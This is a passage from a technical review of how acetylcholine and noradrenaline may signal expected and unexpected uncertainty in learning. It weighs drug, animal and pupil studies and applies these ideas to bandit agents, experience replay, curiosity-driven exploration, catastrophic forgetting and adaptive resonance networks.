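Yu and Dayan simulated 600 trials with five colours, in three blocks with error rates of 1%, 30% and 15%. The acetylcholine signal settled near the true error rate in each block. The noradrenaline signal rose sharply at both changes of colour, but it also produced some false alarms after unlucky runs of errors, mostly when the arrow was unreliable.

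They then halved each signal in turn. With less noradrenaline, the model detected the first change late and missed the second. Its acetylcholine signal gradually rose, because the model attributed the continuing errors to an unreliable arrow. With less acetylcholine, the threshold was too low, and the model treated ordinary errors as changes. Halving both signals impaired the model less than halving either one alone, because a weak noradrenaline signal could still pass a lowered threshold. Experiments on rats had found a similar interaction. Clonidine, a drug that lowers noradrenaline, relieved learning and memory problems that followed damage to the acetylcholine system.

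The model also reproduces some older findings. Nicotine, which mimics acetylcholine, makes people and animals rely less on a predictive cue, while scopolamine, which blocks acetylcholine, makes them rely on it more. In another experiment, rats that had to switch from spatial to visual cues in a maze learned the new cues sooner when given idazoxan, which raises noradrenaline. However, Yu and Dayan knew of these results when they designed the model, so the fit is only modest evidence for it. They proposed the task with coloured arrows as a more specific test.

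### Neither signal is a learning rate

Neither chemical in this model is a learning rate, although people who build gates on learning often borrow from it. The more trials there have been since the last change, the less each new trial moves the estimated error rate, much as in a learner that follows the Kalman gain. Noradrenaline affects this process indirectly, by helping to trigger a switch to a new colour, which restarts the count of trials.

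Yu and Dayan argue that both kinds of uncertainty should promote learning, but they acknowledge that their acetylcholine signal combines uncertainty from ignorance with uncertainty from randomness. After 500 trials with an arrow that is wrong 30% of the time, the signal is still high, although there is almost nothing left to learn about the arrow.

The boundary between the two signals is also unclear. Yu and Dayan point out that a person who has experienced many changes may come to expect them, so uncertainty that was once unexpected becomes expected.

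### Other accounts of the same chemicals

Michael Hasselmo's theory of acetylcholine deals more directly with interference between memories. High acetylcholine weakens the connections through which the hippocampus recalls old memories, so they don't mix with new information as it is stored. Low acetylcholine makes recall easier, and Hasselmo also proposed that during deep sleep it lets the hippocampus pass memories on to the cortex. If he is right, acetylcholine helps protect memories by separating the times for storing and recalling them, regardless of how uncertain the learner is.

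Sebastien Bouret and Susan Sara proposed in 2005 that a brief burst of noradrenaline resets the brain's networks, disrupting the current pattern of activity so that a new pattern suited to the new situation can form. Dayan and Yu's theory had concerned changes over minutes or longer. In *Norepinephrine and Neural Interrupts*, they similarly extended it to brief bursts that interrupt processing within a familiar task. A reset might reduce forgetting if the new situation then engaged different neurons, whose connections could change without affecting older skills. However, the idea of a reset doesn't guarantee that the new pattern uses different neurons.

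Aston-Jones and Cohen (2005), in *An Integrative Theory of Locus Coeruleus-Norepinephrine Function*, link noradrenaline to neuronal gain, which is how steeply a neuron's response increases with its input. In their adaptive gain theory, the locus coeruleus has two modes. In the phasic mode, it fires little at rest but responds to task-relevant events with bursts, which briefly raise gain and help the animal perform. In the tonic mode, it fires steadily at a higher rate, and the animal becomes more distractible and explores other options. The animal moves toward the tonic mode when the current task no longer brings enough reward. An unexpected rule change usually lowers rewards and raises uncertainty, so this theory and Yu and Dayan's both predict more noradrenaline. A task whose rewards decline predictably would better distinguish the two theories.

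Kenji Doya's 2002 paper *Metalearning and Neuromodulation* proposes a role for each of the four main neuromodulators in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. In this scheme, dopamine signals the error in predicted reward, and serotonin determines how much distant rewards count compared with immediate ones. Noradrenaline controls how random the agent's choices are, so it mainly affects behaviour. Acetylcholine controls the learning rate, which makes it the gate on learning.

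The evidence on noradrenaline and randomness is mixed. In *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics*, people explored less randomly after taking propranolol, which blocks some noradrenaline receptors. This suggests noradrenaline adds randomness, but some theories based on gain predict that it makes choices less random. According to the paper, the effect may depend on the level of noradrenaline or on whether the neurons that release it fire steadily or in bursts.

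### What drugs do to human learning

If Yu and Dayan are right, drugs that block acetylcholine should mainly affect how people handle known unreliability, and drugs that block noradrenaline should mainly affect how they respond to change. Marshall, Mathys and colleagues (2016), in *Pharmacological Fingerprints of Contextual Uncertainty*, gave 128 healthy volunteers either a placebo or a drug that blocks receptors for acetylcholine, noradrenaline or dopamine. The volunteers pressed a matching button as quickly as possible whenever one of four images appeared. A hidden rule, which changed every 50 trials, determined which images were more likely to follow each image. People who had learned the current rule responded faster to likely images than to unlikely ones.

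*The Computational, Pharmacological, and Physiological Determinants of Sensory Learning under Uncertainty* (Lawson, Bisby and colleagues, 2021) used a similar approach with 40 people, who took either propranolol or a placebo. A high or low tone predicted whether a face or a house would appear, and the strength of this association changed without warning. Both papers fitted a Bayesian model to reaction times to estimate how quickly each person updated their beliefs about the probabilities under the current rule and about the volatility of those probabilities.

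The table gives the effects compared with a placebo. Marshall and colleagues tested every drug except propranolol.

| Drug | Receptors it blocks | Learning current probabilities | Updating estimated volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biperiden | Acetylcholine | Slower | Faster |
| Prazosin | Noradrenaline (alpha-1) | No clear effect | Possibly faster |
| Propranolol | Noradrenaline (beta) | Slower | Possibly slower |
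| Haloperidol | Dopamine | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Slower learning under biperiden fits Doya's proposal that acetylcholine sets the learning rate. Marshall and colleagues also think that people on the drug attributed chance events to rule changes, as happens in Yu and Dayan's model when acetylcholine is halved, which would explain why they updated their estimates of volatility faster. But biperiden also slowed responses in general and made them less sensitive to people's beliefs. By the end of the experiment, 86% of the biperiden group thought they had taken an active drug, compared with 50% of the placebo group. The analysis adjusted for self-reported alertness, but it still measured learning only indirectly, through reaction times.

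The results for noradrenaline fit the theory less well. The effect of prazosin on volatility was statistically significant on its own, but not after a correction for testing three drugs. It was significant after the correction when Marshall and colleagues stopped adjusting for body weight. Lawson and colleagues expected propranolol to reduce learning about volatility, but the reduction was not significant. Propranolol did slow learning about the current associations, the effect that Marshall and colleagues had found with the acetylcholine blocker but not with prazosin.

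Lawson and colleagues suggest that alpha and beta receptors may have opposite effects on estimated volatility. If so, the effect of noradrenaline would depend on which receptors it reached as well as how much was present. In *Neurophysiological contributors to advantageous risk-taking*, people on propranolol also earned fewer points in a risk-taking game, partly because they learned less about which risks were worth taking. These findings suggest that noradrenaline contributes to ordinary learning as well as to the detection of change. But propranolol also lowers heart rate and blood pressure, so some of its effects may not come from blocking noradrenaline in the brain.

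Jepma, Murphy and colleagues (2016), in *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment*, tried to raise noradrenaline instead of blocking it. They asked 32 people to predict where the next number would fall on a line from 0 to 300. The numbers varied around a centre that jumped on about 8% of trials. The experimenters could calculate the learning rate directly from each change in a person's prediction. Each person did the task once after a placebo and once after atomoxetine, a drug that slows the removal of noradrenaline from the gaps between neurons.

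People adjusted their learning rates sensibly, learning faster after large errors, especially when the numbers were less noisy. After an obvious jump, their average learning rate was 0.78, below a Bayesian model's recommended rate of 0.87. After jumps that were harder to distinguish from noise, it was 0.48, above the recommended 0.26.

Atomoxetine had no effect on the average learning rate. But after a jump, it seemed to raise the rate in people who had learned slowly on the placebo and lower it in those who had learned quickly. Some of this pattern would appear without any drug effect, because extreme results tend to be less extreme when measured again. To check, Jepma and colleagues randomly swapped the labels of the two sessions many times. This produced an equally strong pattern in 4% of cases for the subtle jumps and 7% for the obvious ones. The evidence for a drug effect is suggestive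 at best. Atomoxetine also raises dopamine in the cortex, so the experiment can't show which chemical was responsible for any effect.

### Boosting acetylcholine in mice

Researchers can change the release of a chemical in one part of an animal's brain at a chosen moment. Tu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Acetylcholine modulates prefrontal outcome coding during threat learning under uncertainty*, trained mice to run between two food sites by either of two paths. The mice received an unpleasant puff of air on 75% of runs along one path and 25% of runs along the other. In some mice, the experimenters used light to boost acetylcholine release in part of the prefrontal cortex during each puff.

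Over five days, 14 control mice learned to prefer the safer path, but 18 mice with boosted acetylcholine did not. At first, both groups tended to switch paths on the run after a puff on the safer path. The control mice gradually learned to stay, while the boosted mice kept switching. The control mice's choices also reflected how often puffs had occurred over many previous runs, whereas most of the boosted mice's choices did not. When one path always had a puff and the other never did, both groups learned normally.

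These results are hard to reconcile with a simple reading of Yu and Dayan's model, in which more acetylcholine should make a surprising outcome look like ordinary noise. The mice instead reacted too strongly to single surprises. Doya's scheme fits this behaviour more closely, because a learning rate that is too high would make each new outcome outweigh the long-run average. This does harm when outcomes are random but not when they are certain.

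However, Tu and colleagues argue that a normal burst of acetylcholine limits learning from occasional surprises, and that too much may be as disruptive as too little. They also note that acetylcholine neurons respond about equally to expected and surprising threats. Fibres in the prefrontal cortex respond to a threat but not to its surprising absence. The bursts seem to signal an unpleasant event, and other neurons must compute how surprising it was. Yu and Dayan's theory mainly concerns slower changes in the level of acetylcholine, so this experiment does not rule it out.

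### What pupils and brain waves can show

Many human studies use pupil size to estimate activity in the locus coeruleus. *How uncertain are you?* (Pajkossy, Gesztesi and Racsmány, 2023) reviews several experiments in which pupils widened after outcomes that suggested a change. In some, pupil size before an outcome also reflected how uncertain the person already was.

Their own two experiments, with 26 and 37 people, tried to separate a suspected change from the uncertainty that follows it. Participants guessed which hand of a cartoon figure hid a stone. The figure favoured one hand but sometimes changed its preference. With only two options, a person who is certain that the preference has changed also knows the new answer. Uncertainty is therefore greatest when the probability of a change is 50%, and low when it is close to 0 or 100%. Both the probability of a change and the resulting uncertainty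 affected the pupil. When the figure's preference was weaker, changes had less effect on the pupil and on people's choices, as Yu and Dayan's threshold would predict.

But pupil size also changes with mental effort and emotion, and Pajkossy and colleagues note that it is linked to both noradrenaline and acetylcholine. Pupil size can show that the brain responds to uncertainty without showing which chemical carries the signal. Lawson and colleagues provide some evidence for noradrenaline. In their placebo group, pupils widened when the fitted model estimated higher volatility, and propranolol weakened this relationship without changing the average pupil response.

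Jepma and colleagues also recorded the P3, an electrical response over the scalp that peaked about half a second after each number. A larger P3 predicted a higher learning rate, even after they accounted for the size of the error. They treat the P3 as a sign that the brain has released noradrenaline or dopamine, but drugs that act on acetylcholine also change it. Like the pupil, the P3 reflected both the probability of a change and the person's existing uncertainty. A signal that combines the two may be useful for setting a learning rate, which should rise with either, but it isn't evidence of a signal for unexpected uncertainty alone.

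The evidence from brain imaging is inconclusive. Jepma and colleagues describe an imaging study in which a region that may be the locus coeruleus became less active as unexpected uncertainty rose. They suggest that steady firing might have fallen while bursts grew stronger, but warn that the locus coeruleus is hard to identify with ordinary scanning methods.

### Why one chemical probably does not carry one quantity

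Other neuromodulators affect how fast animals and people learn. Tu and colleagues cite evidence that serotonin and dopamine help adjust learning rates under uncertainty. Jepma and colleagues cite two studies in which people's learning rates varied with genes that affect dopamine. Haloperidol had no clear effect on learning in Marshall and colleagues' task, but testing one drug at one dose can't rule out a role for dopamine.

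The chemicals also influence one another. Noradrenaline fibres in the cortex also release dopamine, and the locus coeruleus has connections in both directions with an important source of dopamine. Effects often follow an inverted U, where performance is best at a moderate level of a chemical and worse above or below it. The same dose can therefore help one person and harm another, as may have happened with atomoxetine. When an experiment finds no average effect, it may be because opposite effects in different people cancelled out.

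*Improving the adaptive and continuous learning capabilities of artificial neural networks* warns against giving each chemical a single role and recommends that artificial networks combine several neuromodulatory signals that act over different timescales and in different parts of the network. Such a system may resemble the brain more closely, but it is harder to test because the signals interact. Experimenters need to remove them separately and in combination to find out which ones contribute to any improvement in performance.

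Yu and Dayan's distinction can still be useful to engineers, because an artificial learner can compute both kinds of uncertainty whether or not two chemicals carry them in the brain. But the biological evidence can't justify a particular gate. Blocking acetylcholine receptors slowed learning in people, and boosting acetylcholine made mice react too strongly to single outcomes. Both findings suggest that acetylcholine speeds learning, but neither shows that it should rise whenever outcomes are unreliable.

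### What protects old memories

Most of these experiments measure how people adapt within a single session. Lawson and colleagues' task had three blocks of about eight minutes each, and Jepma and colleagues' task lasted half an hour. The learning rates in these tasks measure how quickly people respond to a new situation, but not whether they still remember an old one. Forgetting even helped in Jepma and colleagues' task, because old positions on the line became irrelevant after each jump.

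The models have the same limitation. Yu and Dayan's model starts a new estimate of an arrow's error rate each time it switches to that arrow's colour, so if the original colour becomes relevant again, the model has to learn its reliability from the beginning. Marshall and colleagues used every hidden rule three times, and this repetition could in principle reveal whether people remembered the rules. But their Bayesian model keeps only one running estimate for each pair of images, so it can't represent a rule that a person remembers but isn't currently using.

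People can also respond to uncertainty by relying more on memories of single events. Nicholas, Daw and Shohamy (2022), in *Uncertainty alters the balance between incremental learning and episodic memory*, asked 254 people to choose between two decks of cards. One deck paid more on average, but the better deck changed after an average of 10 trials in one condition and 20 in the other. Some cards showed an object that the person had seen once before, and these paid the same amount as they had the first time. When the memory of a card and the average value of its deck favored different choices, people relied more on the memory if the decks changed more often. They also relied more on it when they were more uncertain about the decks, as estimated by a model of their learning. A second group of 223 people showed the same general pattern.

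A system with both kinds of memory can adapt without relying only on changes to its running estimates, because it can still recall a single card after the estimate for that card's deck has changed. Nicholas and colleagues did not test which neuromodulators were involved, but their results suggest that uncertainty can also affect which memory guides behaviour.

The hippocampus may also protect older memories. During rest and sleep, it reactivates patterns of activity from earlier experience, and many researchers think this replay helps the cortex learn gradually without overwriting existing knowledge. *Improving the adaptive and continuous learning capabilities of artificial neural networks* notes that overlapping information can cause serious interference in people with amnesia, which often follows damage to the hippocampus. This interference only loosely resembles catastrophic forgetting,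 and healthy people also experience some of it, such as when learning a new sport disrupts the movements they learned for a similar one. But the comparison suggests that the brain's resistance to forgetting depends on more than a signal that speeds or slows learning.

The brain might also separate memories within individual neurons. The Transmitter's *How brains prevent ‘catastrophic forgetting’* (2026) describes a model in which inhibition acts on single dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives most of its input. According to a summary by the research institute SyNergy (2026), the current context determines where inhibition allows plasticity. A neuron can then join one group of cells through one branch and another group through a different branch, without erasing the connections it learned earlier. The simulated network could recall a whole group from partial input and used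 context to distinguish similar-looking images.

This mechanism resembles the selective gate in the two-weight example, but the evidence for complete protection by dendrites so far comes from a model. According to a press release from the science news service idw, experiments in which mice switched between easy and difficult tasks found that dendrites and the inhibitory neurons acting on them play a central part in flexible learning. This supports a role for dendrites but doesn't show that separate branches store separate skills.

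Inhibition can also create a trade-off between telling similar experiences apart and keeping memories stable. In *Inhibitory tone in the dentate gyrus dynamically prioritizes memory flexibility or stability*, Marcos (2026) studied the dentate gyrus, the part of the hippocampus that sends signals to CA3. When mice learned about similar experiences with less inhibition there, they later distinguished them better, but their memories became more vulnerable to interference, especially when there were many to store. More inhibition made memories more stable but similar experiences harder to tell apart. Prince and colleagues found that acetylcholine and noradrenaline reduce inhibition at the next stage of the same pathway. If the trade-off also applies there, releasing these chemicals could help a new memory form while making similar older ones more vulnerable to interference.

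A noradrenaline signal could still help a system with separate dendrites by indicating that the context has changed. But the system would also need to identify the new context to choose the right branches. When a familiar task returned, it would have to select the branches that had learned that task, and a general signal of change wouldn't identify them.

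## Setting an agent's learning rate from two uncertainties

Lee and colleagues propose a procedure for turning theories about acetylcholine and noradrenaline into settings for an agent that learns from rewards, and test it on a small example. The agent adapts well when rewards change, but the test can't measure whether the agent remembers anything.

### From a chemical to a setting

The procedure consists of four questions. The table shows how Lee and colleagues answer them for the two chemicals.

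| Question | Noradrenaline | Acetylcholine |
|---|---|---|
| What does the chemical do? | Makes choices more random | Sets the learning rate |
| What does it signal? | Unexpected uncertainty | The balance between two uncertainties |
| What can the agent measure in its place? | Epistemic uncertainty | Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty |
| Which function gives the setting? | Randomness = average epistemic uncertainty | Rate = epistemic / (epistemic + aleatoric) |

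The first row builds on Doya, who linked noradrenaline to the randomness of choices and acetylcholine to the learning rate. Doya's argument rests on brief bursts of noradrenaline, which accompany less random choices. Lee and colleagues instead link more noradrenaline to more random choices, because they use its steady level, which is high when animals explore.

Doya's proposal that acetylcholine sets the learning rate is hard to combine with Yu and Dayan's theory that it rises with expected uncertainty. If both were true, an agent would learn fastest from its noisiest options. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by adopting a later proposal from Marshall and colleagues, in which acetylcholine reflects how the brain divides its uncertainty between noise within a situation and changes of situation.

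They acknowledge that matching expected uncertainty to aleatoric and unexpected uncertainty to epistemic is only a rough analogy. Other mappings to the brain are possible. For instance, Jepma and colleagues linked noradrenaline to the learning rate after a change, though on weak evidence. *Modeling Neuromodulation as a Framework to Integrate Uncertainty in General Cognitive Architectures* assigns a different dimension of uncertainty to each of the four main neuromodulators. The agent could work well even if the biology behind it were wrong, because its learning rate has the same form as the Kalman gain.

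### The Doya-DaYu agent

Lee and colleagues call their example the Doya-DaYu agent, after Doya, Dayan and Yu. It plays a multi-armed bandit, a game in which the player repeatedly chooses among several options, or arms, with unknown average payouts.

The agent contains an ensemble of learners, each with its own estimate of every arm's average reward. The variance of these estimates serves as the arm's epistemic uncertainty. For the aleatoric part, the agent keeps a running average of its squared errors:

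noise estimate ← noise estimate + step × (error² − noise estimate)

The two quantities then set each arm's learning rate. The average epistemic uncertainty over all arms sets the temperature, which determines how random the agent's choices are. The signals therefore gate both exploration and changes to stored values.

Suppose the agent has two arms and five learners:

| | Noisy, well-known arm | Quiet, poorly known arm |
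|---|---|---|
| The five estimates | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Epistemic uncertainty | 0.004 | 2 |
| Aleatoric uncertainty | 4 | 0.25 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.89 |

Both arms have an average estimate of 2. If each gives a reward of 3, the estimate rises by 0.001 for the noisy arm and by 0.89 for the quiet arm. The temperature is about 1, so if one arm seemed better by 1 point, the agent would choose it 73% of the time. At a temperature of 0.1, the agent would almost always choose it.

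The temperature formula is flawed because it depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the differences between arms by ten but the variances by a hundred. The learning rate is a ratio, so it stays the same, but the agent's choices become more random even though the problem hasn't changed.

A sudden change is harder for the agent to handle. Suppose the agent has learned the quiet arm well enough that its epistemic uncertainty about the arm is 0.004, and the arm's average payout then falls from 2 to −2. The next error is about −4, but the five learners still agree, so the learning rate is only 0.004/0.254, or 0.016. The squared error of 16 also raises the noise estimate, which lowers the rate further. The rate can recover only if the learners' estimates diverge, for example because they learn from different samples of the rewards. In Lee and colleagues'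 experiment, learning rates did jump after each change and then decay.

### The changing-bandit experiment

The experiment used five arms. Their average payouts were between −5 and 5, and the standard deviation of the noise was between 0.001 and 2. After each block of 500 choices, there was a 40% chance that all the payouts would change to new random values. Lee and colleagues ran the experiment 210 times.

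They compared their agent with two others. The Boltzmann agent chose arms by the same kind of random rule, but with a constant learning rate and temperature. Discounted-UCB added a bonus to the estimated value of arms it had rarely tried, and gave older choices less weight when counting how often it had tried each arm.

Lee and colleagues measured regret, the reward an agent loses by not always choosing the best arm. The Doya-DaYu agent had higher regret than its rivals just after a change, but lower regret later and lower total regret over the experiment. Lee and colleagues tuned both rivals by searching over many settings but did not tune their own agent, so the tuning, if anything, favored the rivals.

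The experiment doesn't show that the adaptive learning rate gave Lee and colleagues' agent its advantage, because no agent in the comparison adapted only its learning rate or only its temperature. Lee and colleagues suggest that both rivals explored too much. The best settings for the Boltzmann agent included a temperature of 4, at which it chooses the better of two arms only 56% of the time when they differ by 1 point. Their own agent could explore after a change and then explore less, which might account for most of its advantage.

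Two further versions had information that a real agent would lack. The "aleatoric oracle" received the true noise variance of each arm, and the "full oracle" also received its true epistemic uncertainty. Performance improved with each addition, and by the end of a block the full oracle chose the best arm significantly more often than the rivals did.

Lee and colleagues interpret this as support for their framework, and expect better estimates of uncertainty to narrow the gap. But the full oracle calculates epistemic uncertainty by subtracting the noise variance from its total expected squared error, which leaves the squared distance between its estimate and the truth. When the quiet arm's payout falls by 4, epistemic uncertainty jumps to 16 and the learning rate to 0.98. This effectively gives the oracle immediate information that its estimate is wrong, which no measure of disagreement can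 guarantee.

The two settings also interact. In a simulation with two arms that periodically swapped payouts, Lee and colleagues raised the temperature around some of the swaps. The extra exploration didn't always speed up learning, because it reduced the agent's uncertainty sooner and so lowered the learning rate. More exploration did help when they held the learning rate constant.

### Scaling up by choosing memories

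The bandit agent stores one number per arm, but most current agents use large networks. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, applied the same two uncertainties to agents that play Atari video games. These agents store past experiences and train on them repeatedly. The usual way of choosing among them favours experiences with large errors, so the agent keeps returning to random events. The new method instead gives each experience the priority

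½ × log(1 + epistemic / aleatoric)

If k is the Doya-DaYu learning rate for the same uncertainties, this priority equals −½ × log(1 − k), so the two formulas rank experiences in the same order. An epistemic uncertainty of 4 with an aleatoric uncertainty of 1 gives a rate of 0.80 and a priority of 0.80. Swapping the two uncertainties gives a rate of 0.20 and a priority of 0.11. The priority gates weight changes by setting how often the network trains on each experience.

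Carrasco-Davis and colleagues also address the problem of learners that agree but are wrong. They measure epistemic uncertainty as the ensemble's disagreement plus the squared distance between its average prediction and the observed target. In the quiet-arm example, this measure would rise to 16 as soon as the payout fell.

However, a single observed target contains noise, so even after the ensemble has learned an arm's average perfectly, the added term equals the noise variance on average. The priority therefore never falls to zero, although dividing by the aleatoric uncertainty stops the noisiest experiences from dominating. If an agent used this measure to set its learning rate directly, a random error of typical size would produce a rate of one half.

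On 57 Atari games, the method achieved a higher median score than the methods it was compared with, including an ensemble that differed only in using ordinary error-based priorities. This is good evidence that separating ignorance from noise helps in large networks. But the benchmark tests each game separately, so it measures how well agents learn a game, not whether they remember it after learning another.

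### Signals that direct attention

Zou, Kolouri and colleagues (2019), in *Neuromodulated Goal-Driven Perception in Uncertain Domains*, borrowed more directly from Yu and Dayan. Their network receives two noisy handwritten digits and must identify the one that matches a hidden goal (even, odd, low or high). If the digits are 4 and 7, for example, the target is 4 when the goal is "even" or "low".

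Four units modelled on acetylcholine neurons each track one goal, and the network tends to choose the goal whose unit is most active. It then highlights the pixels relevant to that goal and identifies the digit. A correct answer multiplies the chosen goal's unit by 1.04 and a single noradrenaline-like unit by 0.97. A wrong answer multiplies them by 0.99 and 1.02. All five units return to their starting values when

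noradrenaline > average acetylcholine / (0.5 + average acetylcholine)

The acetylcholine units start at 1 and the noradrenaline unit at 0.25. If the acetylcholine units stayed at 1, a reset would take 50 wrong answers in a row. When right and wrong answers are mixed, the noradrenaline unit tends to rise only if more than about 61% are wrong.

Zou and colleagues' network uses the threshold from Yu and Dayan's model, but acetylcholine has the opposite meaning. In Yu and Dayan's model, acetylcholine rises when a cue is unreliable, which raises the threshold and makes the system more tolerant of errors. In the network, it rises when a goal succeeds, so an unreliable goal lowers the threshold and makes false alarms more likely.

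The main goal changed about every 400 trials. When it applied on 99% of trials, the network answered correctly 67% of the time. When it applied on 70% of trials and the opposite goal applied on the rest, accuracy fell to 42%. That 58% error rate was close to the level at which the noradrenaline unit's activity starts to rise, and resets became more frequent. Always choosing the current main goal could have scored nearly 70%, minus any mistakes in reading the digits. Zou and colleagues report no version without the reset, so the reset's contribution is unclear.

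The network's weights stay fixed throughout this test, so the uncertainty signals can't cause or prevent forgetting in them. The signals gate attention and the choice of goal. The network has already learned all four goals, so a reset only makes it search among skills it still has.

### Signals that steer curiosity

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, which they later retitled *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs*, use uncertainty to guide exploration. Their agent predicts each next observation and estimates how noisy it will be. Its reward for curiosity is

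squared prediction error − η × predicted noise variance

where η determines how strongly noise reduces the reward. To train the noise estimate, they minimize

squared error / (2 × variance) + log(variance) / 2

Predicting a large variance reduces the penalty for errors but increases the second term. The best compromise is a predicted variance equal to the average squared error. The curiosity reward for a truly random picture therefore averages zero when η is 1.

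They tested the agent in small grid worlds with four or six rooms, where one action filled about half of the next observation with random values. An agent that sought out large errors explored far fewer places when this action was available, while the agent that subtracted noise was almost unaffected. In the games Mario and Space Invaders, the noise-subtracting agent also beat three other curiosity methods when an action could produce random images, but two of them did better than it without this distraction.

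Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the method has to tell noise from ignorance in unfamiliar places, where estimates of noise are least reliable. If the network mistook ignorance for noise, the agent would stop exploring something it could have learned.

The signal mainly gates exploration. It also has a smaller effect on learning, because dividing each error by the predicted variance shrinks the weight changes that noisy observations cause in the prediction network.

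Mavor-Parker and colleagues propose that acetylcholine represents aleatoric uncertainty, so it would be high where little is left to learn, whereas in Lee and colleagues' scheme it would be low there. Both agents are sensible designs, which is another reason not to treat an agent's success as evidence about the brain.

*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) describes a power-grid control agent that adds a bonus for epistemic uncertainty when it chooses actions during training. The bonus shrinks as training goes on. Like the curiosity reward, it affects which data the agent collects but not its learning rate.

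### Fast adaptation can mean fast forgetting

An agent that stores one value per arm can adapt only by overwriting that value, as can a network with a single weight. After three updates at a learning rate of 0.8, the old estimate has a weight of less than 1% in the new one.

In Lee and colleagues' main experiment, remembering old estimates doesn't help the agent, because each change brings new random payouts. When earlier payouts return, as in the two-armed simulation, the agent has to relearn them after every swap.

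Whether new learning must replace old learning depends on the kind of change. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes "virtual drift", in which an agent meets new observations, from "real drift", in which the correct action for the same observation changes. In real drift, for example, a robot might be rewarded for touching an object and later punished for touching the same one. Old and new solutions can coexist in virtual drift but conflict in real drift, where the agent can keep both only if it also represents which situation it is in.

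de la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo (2026), in *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces*, present an agent called MORPHIN that faces real drift with a single table of values. When its rewards shift, it returns to fully random exploration. Large errors also raise its learning rate, whether they come from change or from noise. In a grid of 9 by 9 cells, the goal moved between two opposite corners every 300 attempts. The table shows how many attempts each agent needed before its behaviour settled.

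| Change of goal | Ordinary agent | MORPHIN |
|---|---|---|
| To the second corner, for the first time | 256 | 136 |
| Back to the first corner | Did not settle | 175 |
| To the second corner again | Did not settle | 168 |

MORPHIN clearly adapts faster, and de la Rosa and colleagues claim that it also reduces catastrophic forgetting, because its table still holds high values for both corners at the end. But if it had kept a usable solution for the first corner, returning there should have taken fewer attempts than learning the second corner for the first time, and it took 39 more. Random exploration after each change accounts for some of these attempts, so the comparison can't rule out partial memory, but it provides no evidence that earlier learning helped. The high learning rate is also intended to cause forgetting, since the paper describes it as a way to "rapidly overwrite the obsolete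 knowledge".

In *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026), a simulated walking robot learns a model of how its body moves and uses the model to train its behaviour. When the model's prediction error jumps above its recent level, the robot responds by discarding most of its stored experience, keeping only the latest 10,000 of about 150,000 steps. After gravity doubled, this robot eventually reached an average score of 459, compared with 256 for one that kept everything. After the motors lost half their strength, the scores were 467 and 173.

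When gravity rose by only half, however, discarding old data lowered the robot's score. The robot that kept all its data recovered to about 900, while the one that discarded old data reached only about 716, because much of the old experience was still useful. Yang did not test what happened when gravity returned to normal. A robot that has deleted its old data can no longer replay them, so the method removes one of the best protections against forgetting.

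Lowering the learning rate after trouble has the opposite drawback. If the task has really changed, the agent keeps more of its old solution but takes longer to learn the new one. *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (Zhang, Su and Li, 2026) describes an agent that slows its learning when its training becomes unstable. The experiments randomly reversed the signal that tells the agent which actions to favour. In runs from 23 saved versions of an agent, this method finished with the higher reward in 13 cases and ordinary training in 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A drop in reward triggered the slowdown in these experiments, and a real change of task would also cause such a drop.

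### Keeping the old solution somewhere else

An agent can avoid this trade-off by storing more than one solution. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* describes a learner that keeps several running estimates, each with its own constant learning rate, and changes how much it relies on each. Ten outcomes after a change, an estimate with a rate of 0.01 retains 90% of its old value, while one with a rate of 0.8 has adapted almost completely. The slow estimate also loses the old value if the new situation lasts long enough.

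In *Fast adaptation to rule switching using neuronal surprise*, Barry and Gerstner (2024) simulated a network of spiking neurons that received sequences of images and learned the rule for which images could follow each one. A surprising image increased activity in the network, which raised plasticity. When the rule changed, this network adapted faster and more accurately than one with a constant learning rate, but each new rule overwrote the last.

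They then gave the network five separate modules and a sequence that switched among four rules. Only the module with the smallest prediction error learned. When a familiar rule returned, the network usually switched quickly to the module that had learned it. When a rule was completely new, surprise was greater and an unused module took over.

In the version with one module, larger errors caused larger changes to the old rule. With several modules, a moderate error refined the current module, but a very large error usually meant that another module now predicted best, so the old module stopped changing.

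Some evidence suggests that surprise plays a similar role in people. *Fluctuations in arousal reflect latent state transitions that facilitate behavioural optimization* reports that stronger signs of arousal in brain waves and pupils accompanied faster learning when surprising events marked lasting changes, but slower learning when they were one-offs. This fits a signal that prompts the brain to switch to another representation of the situation, which may call for faster or slower learning. A signal that only raised the learning rate would have sped up learning in both cases.

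Barry and Gerstner's network works well only if it has at least as many modules as there are rules. It must also recognize a returning rule from its own prediction errors, which is easier when the rules lead to clearly different predictions.

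## Match thresholds that switch learning on or off

Barry and Gerstner gave their network a fixed number of modules. Networks based on adaptive resonance theory, which Stephen Grossberg began to publish in 1976, instead store categories, each with its own template, and add a new one when an input fits none of them well enough. Vigilance is the degree of match an input needs before it can change a stored category's template. It is a hard gate, because an input that falls short leaves the template unchanged.

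### From input to category

Brito da Silva, Elnabarawy and Wunsch (2019), in *A Survey of Adaptive Resonance Theory Neural Network Models for Engineering Applications*, describe a sequence that these networks share:

1. The input activates every category to some degree, and the most active category wins.
2. The network compares the winner's template with the input.
3. If the match reaches the vigilance level, the winner's template changes to take in the input. Grossberg calls this state resonance.
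4. If the match is too low, the network switches the winner off for this input and tests the next most active category.
5. If every category fails, the network creates a new one, with the input as its template.

A large mismatch therefore blocks learning in the old category and starts learning at full speed in a new one, so the network can adapt quickly without overwriting the old template.

Vigilance determines how broad the categories become. At 0, the first winner always passes. At 1, only a perfect match does, so nearly every new input gets its own category. Grossberg (2017), in *Acetylcholine Neuromodulation in Normal and Abnormal Learning and Memory*, gives the example of faces, where low vigilance produces a category for faces in general and high vigilance produces one for the front view of a friend's face. He argues for keeping vigilance as low as accurate prediction allows, to save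 memory. In practice the right level is hard to find. Brito da Silva and colleagues remark that the user has to choose the vigilance instead of the number of categories.

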